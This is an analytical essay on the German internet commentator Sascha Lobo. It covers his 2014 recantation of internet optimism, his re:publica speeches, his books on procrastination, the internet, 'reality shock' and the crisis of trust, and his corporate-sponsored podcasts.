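In January 2014 Lobo wrote a long essay for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* newspaper saying he had been wrong about the internet. He had thought it was the ideal medium for democracy and personal liberation. Now he concluded that governments and companies were using it for surveillance and control, and he declared it broken. He admitted that his mistake had been naive, the kind that looks worst in an expert.

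"Die digitale Kränkung des Menschen" builds on an idea of Sigmund Freud's. A *Kränkung* is an injury to someone's pride, and Freud wrote in 1917 that science had injured humanity's pride three times: Copernicus moved the earth out of the centre of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and psychoanalysis showed that the conscious self does not control the mind. Lobo added a fourth, digital injury, the discovery that the internet, supposedly an instrument of freedom, works very well for controlling people.

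The comparison is rather grand, because Copernicus contradicted something nearly everyone in Europe believed, whereas the belief that the internet would set people free was strongest among those who worked with it or wrote about it. Even they did not all share it. Moglen had warned Lobo's own conference two years earlier, and German hackers and data protection officials had worried about surveillance for much longer. So the essay describes the disappointment of one group, including Lobo, better than it describes an injury to humanity.

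"Broken" is an odd word, since the network still carried data as well as ever and worked well for the NSA. Lobo distinguished the internet as it existed from the idea of connecting people digitally, which he still defended, and he wanted a new optimism about it. But he explained what had gone wrong much more clearly than what anyone should do next.

Lobo deserves some credit for admitting to a national newspaper's readers that he had misunderstood something basic about the internet, since companies paid him to explain it.

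### "You have failed"

In May Lobo told the re:publica audience what to do next. Matteoni (2014), in *Wo bist du, Netzgemeinde?* ("Where are you, net community?"), reported that Lobo was furious, or at least tried to appear so. He told the German net community "Ihr habt versagt" ("you have failed"), again using *ihr*.

Lobo cited a lack of donations as evidence. If these people valued a free and open internet, he argued, they would fund the groups that defend it, such as the association Digitale Gesellschaft and the news site Netzpolitik.org. Yet after a year of revelations about the NSA, both were still badly underfunded, which he considered dangerous for democracy as well as for the internet. He told the audience that sharing posts and signing indignant petitions was no longer enough, and that they should transfer real money rather than bitcoins.

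The argument makes a good deal of sense. A free internet benefits everyone, including people who pay nothing to defend it, so each person can leave the paying to others, which economists call free-riding. But even small donations would have added up. More than 6,000 people attended that year, and if 6,000 had each given five euros a month, the groups would have received a total of 360,000 euros a year, enough for several full-time staff.

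Low donations may not prove indifference, since some listeners may have given time, or money to other causes. Lobo presumably shouted at the audience because they were the most likely to listen, but it was a little unfair to hold them responsible for the whole country when most Germans who would benefit from better privacy laws were not at re:publica.

The larger difficulty, Matteoni found, was that hardly anyone wanted to belong to the *Netzgemeinde* (internet community). Visitors let Lobo call them by the name and then hurried to another panel, where speakers tried to define it. The conference had begun as a meeting of bloggers at the Kalkscheune in Berlin. By 2014 it had 350 panels, 18 stages and sponsors such as Daimler, Microsoft and Deutsche Bank, and some of the older visitors missed the early days. Matteoni thought the refusal to identify with the community was a bit comical, since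 even the people who complained about the sponsors wore the same colourful trainers and drank the same caffeinated mate as everyone else. They also all applauded whenever a speaker mentioned asylum for Snowden.

People don't feel they owe money to a common cause just because they share tastes and an opinion of Snowden. A church can ask its members for contributions because they know they are members, but Lobo was asking people who had never joined anything. He seems to have partly realized this. He had bought the domain netzgemeinde.de, and he threatened to present his own opinion as his listeners' if they did nothing. Matteoni remarked that Lobo could already do that at *Spiegel Online*.

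Other speakers at the same conference explained public apathy differently. The media researcher Friedemann Karig thought that surveillance lacked a gripping story, because the digital world is full of pleasure, unlike the grey world of Orwell's *1984*. Jillian York, of the American digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the programmer Jacob Appelbaum wanted ordinary people to encrypt their messages, and compared encryption to safer sex. Jean Peters, of the activist group Peng Collective, hoped for a sort of Greenpeace of digital rights, whose members would chain themselves to servers. Peters had just displeased Google by posing as its representative on the main stage and introducing a "personalised drone" for watching one's family.

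Lobo's proposal was the easiest of these to carry out, since a bank transfer takes only a few minutes. It is unclear whether many people made one. Matteoni feared that the common snipe, a wading bird Lobo had mentioned while comparing digital rights with bird protection, would be the first to benefit. The organisers of a lecture in Berlin that June reported in CreativeMornings' *Sascha Lobo talks about digital freedom* (2014) that the speech had earned him a lot of respect.

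Netzpolitik.org received many donations in the summer of 2015, when federal prosecutors were investigating two of its journalists for treason because they had published the domestic intelligence service's plans for monitoring the internet. This suggests that many people were willing to donate once they saw particular journalists in trouble, whereas they had probably found it harder to feel a general duty to support the free internet.

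### Optimism without reasons

Matteoni compared Lobo in 2014 to someone after a separation who had moved from grief to anger, with acceptance and a fresh start still to come. His next re:publica speech, in May 2016, fits the joke quite well. According to re:publica's minute-by-minute account, *The Age of Trotzdem* (2016), he recalled that bloggers used to believe their articles could change the world, and said that this hope was long gone. He still called for optimism about the internet and society. The only reason he gave was contrariness, and he got the audience to shout "Trotzdem!" ("Anyway!") together, timidly at first.

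This is a weak argument, because the same shout would support optimism about anything. It makes more sense as advice on motivation. People who wait for good reasons to be hopeful may stop working on a problem they could have improved. In his 2014 speech, Lobo had tried to shame people into working, and he may have concluded that this was not enough.

He also argued that using a particular piece of software no longer set anyone apart, since even the CSU, Bavaria's conservative party, was on Snapchat. This was a considerable retreat from *Wir nennen es Arbeit*, in which a laptop and a wireless connection had distinguished a new kind of worker.

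The book's picture of freelance life had also become bleaker. Lobo described "platform capitalism", a term he had used in his column in 2014, as a system in which companies such as Uber bend the rules of the market. These platforms connect customers with workers, set many of the conditions and take a share of each payment, while the worker usually bears the risk of a slow day. An Uber driver may resemble a digital bohemian in having no permanent job or fixed hours and arranging everything through the newest technology, but has little say over the price.

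Lobo's boldest claim was that Pegida, the anti-Islam movement that had been marching in Dresden since late 2014, was "nothing more than an offline online community". He concluded that online is offline and offline is online. Pegida started as a Facebook group, so he had a point about how its supporters found each other. But "nothing more" goes too far, because far-right groups had been marching in Dresden for years before Pegida began. His conclusion also undermines his example, since hatred can move from the internet to the street only if the two are different places.

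He ended by urging media people to become "entrepreneurial activists" who would build a humane internet for the next generation. In 2014 he had wanted donors instead. A business does not have to ask for donations every year, but it needs customers, and Lobo had seen at adical how quickly people become suspicious of activists who have them.

(He opened the speech by saying that he gave 60 to 80 absurdly well-paid lectures a year and that this was the only one that frightened him. Then he said that was a lie, without making clear which part, so the figure is not much use.)

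### The books with Kathrin Passig

In *Dinge geregelt kriegen – ohne einen Funken Selbstdisziplin* (2008, "getting things done without a spark of self-discipline"), Sascha Lobo and Kathrin Passig defended people who put things off, whom they called LOBOs, for "Lifestyle of Bad Organisation". They mainly argued that procrastinators should stop trying to become disciplined and arrange their lives so that they need less discipline, for instance by dropping tasks, handing them to others or waiting until they go away. In *Kathrin Passig und Sascha Lobo im Interview*, a book fair podcast, Tischer (2008) asked whether a good title is enough to sell a book, and Lobo thought it was not.

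The advice is kinder than most self-help advice, and probably more realistic about how little people change. It suits people who can drop a dull project, such as writers, much better than people such as nurses, who have to work their night shifts.

After his novel about the New Economy, *Strohfeuer* (2010), Lobo wrote another book with Passig, *Internet – Segen oder Fluch* (2012, "the internet: blessing or curse"). In it they go through the standard disputes about the internet, such as those over copyright and privacy, and try to make each side understand the other's arguments. Passig had shown in a 2009 essay that critics raise much the same objections to each new technology, in much the same order.

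Recognising a familiar objection to technology is useful when a newspaper announces that some device is ruining the young, but it can also mislead, because the objection may still be correct. Before June 2013, well-informed people tended to dismiss anyone who said that the state was reading everybody's e-mail as an alarmist. Lobo apologised for his naivety fifteen months after *Segen oder Fluch* came out.

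### Realitätsschock

*Realitätsschock* (2019) extends that experience to many other subjects. Lobo uses the term "reality shock" for the sudden recognition that the world is different from what people had thought or hoped. He connects many such shocks with globalisation and digitisation. The book's subtitle translates as "Ten lessons from the present".

The opening chapters of *Realitätsschock* show how far Lobo had moved from writing about the web. They cover climate, migration, integration, the political shift to the right and China. The first four fill 164 pages, 122 of them about migrants and the Germans who vote against them. The heading on integration, "... but these strangers are not from here", comes from the German translation of *Asterix*, in which an old villager insists that he has nothing against strangers in general.

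Lobo still brings the subject back to technology where he can, calling migration today a "highly digital phenomenon". There is some truth in this. In 2015 many refugees used their phones to find routes, compare smugglers and stay in touch with relatives who had already arrived, all of which make a journey less risky, or at least less frightening.

But phones do more to explain how people travel than why they leave. Germany received about 438,000 asylum applications in 1992, when almost nobody had a mobile phone, because there was war in Yugoslavia and communism had collapsed across eastern Europe. Someone who took Lobo's phrase too literally might expect a government to control migration by controlling information, but wars would still drive people to leave.

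The idea of a shock also leaves unclear who was shocked. The climate chapter is about how "we" suddenly notice that our way of life has consequences, but climate scientists had been publishing warnings since the 1970s and 1980s, much as Moglen and others had warned about surveillance. In both cases the information was available, and most people, including Lobo in the case of surveillance, had not taken it seriously enough. Calling this a "shock" makes their inattention sound like something that happened to them.

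Lobo could fairly reply that a society's response depends on when most people notice a problem, rather than when specialists do. German politicians reacted to the mass school strikes for the climate in 2019, decades after the basic science was settled. The book is more convincing as an account of public attention than of the events themselves.

Lobo added a chapter on the "corona shock" to the 2020 paperback. The pandemic fits his concept well because it changed almost everyone's daily life within weeks, although epidemiologists had also expected something like it.

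### Die große Vertrauenskrise

*Die große Vertrauenskrise* (2023, "the great crisis of trust") appears to be Lobo's most recent book. It deals with the public's loss of trust in institutions, and with how people may stop believing those who inform them if they keep finding out that the world is not as they were told. In the subtitle, Lobo calls the book a *Bewältigungskompass*, a compass for coping.

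The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that people should aim to trust those who deserve it, not simply to trust more, because trusting someone unreliable is a mistake. In 2014, for example, Lobo rightly told thousands of people not to believe the government's reassurances about surveillance. If they had all listened, a survey would have recorded a fall in trust.

Germans' approval of their government rose steeply in the first months of the pandemic and fell again as the measures dragged on, which looks more like people judging performance than a general collapse of trust. The internet makes mistakes easier to find and pass on, so an institution that blunders no more often than it did in 1980 may look far worse today. If so, better conduct would help only partly, and institutions would also have to get better at admitting errors in public, as Lobo did in his essay.

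### Podcasts

Lobo has tried several kinds of podcast, including the *Debatten-Podcast* for *Der Spiegel*, in which he responded to readers' reactions to his columns. Critics got more of an answer there than in a comment section, though he chose which of them to answer.

In the podcast *Feel the News*, Sascha and Jule Lobo discuss the debate that has stirred up the strongest feelings in Germany that week, whether outrage, anger or enthusiasm. New episodes come out on Thursdays, according to the podcast's directory entry on Podnews. The approach is appealing because people often argue about a policy when they are really upset about something else, and a long conversation can bring that out. The drawback is that the week's loudest quarrel has already had plenty of attention, and a dull subject such as pension reform may matter more.

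Listeners give the programme a middling average of 3.6 across 8,945 ratings, though people who dislike a political podcast's opinions can mark it down without having heard much of it. The couple also have a podcast called *POV*. Podstatus' *Top News Podcasts in Germany* placed it 29th on Spotify's news chart, a few places ahead of one of *Der Spiegel*'s programmes and behind one co-hosted by Jakob Augstein, Lobo's former fellow columnist.

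His technology podcasts have had corporate partners. He made *Zukunft verstehen* ("understanding the future") with Cisco, the American maker of network equipment. According to Eyes & Ears of Europe's *Podcast tip zukunft verstehen with Sascha Lobo*, it came out every two weeks and dealt mainly with AI and its effects on education, society and cybersecurity. Cisco sells security products, so it had a commercial interest in cybersecurity.

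Lobo's more recent podcast, *Tech, KI & Schmetterlinge* ("tech, AI and butterflies"), is a collaboration with Schwarz Digits, the IT division of the group that owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. He interviews people from business, research and public life. An undated Apple Podcasts chart ranks it second among technology podcasts in Germany.

Three episodes from the winter of 2025–26 show the range. In *Tech, KI & Schmetterlinge* on Christmas Eve, Lobo talked to the butterfly researcher Samira Waldmann in a Potsdam butterfly house, partly about parallels between metamorphosis and digital transformation. A week later, he and the journalist Marcus Schwarze spent 72 minutes discussing the best AI tools of 2025 and the biggest disappointments. The 7 January episode covered longevity and why data, wearable devices, AI and Silicon Valley money had made it fashionable.

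Lobo also gives talks about technology, and had two slots, of 15 and 30 minutes, at the OMR festival in Hamburg on 7 May 2024. He has a podcast with Schwarz Digits, which sells cloud computing and security services. According to *Tech, AI & Butterflies*, the company's page about the podcast, guests frequently come from firms in the company's own group.

Lobo is at least open about this, since the company's name appears next to his in the credits. But listeners can't easily tell which guests he would have invited or what he would have asked them if someone else had been paying.
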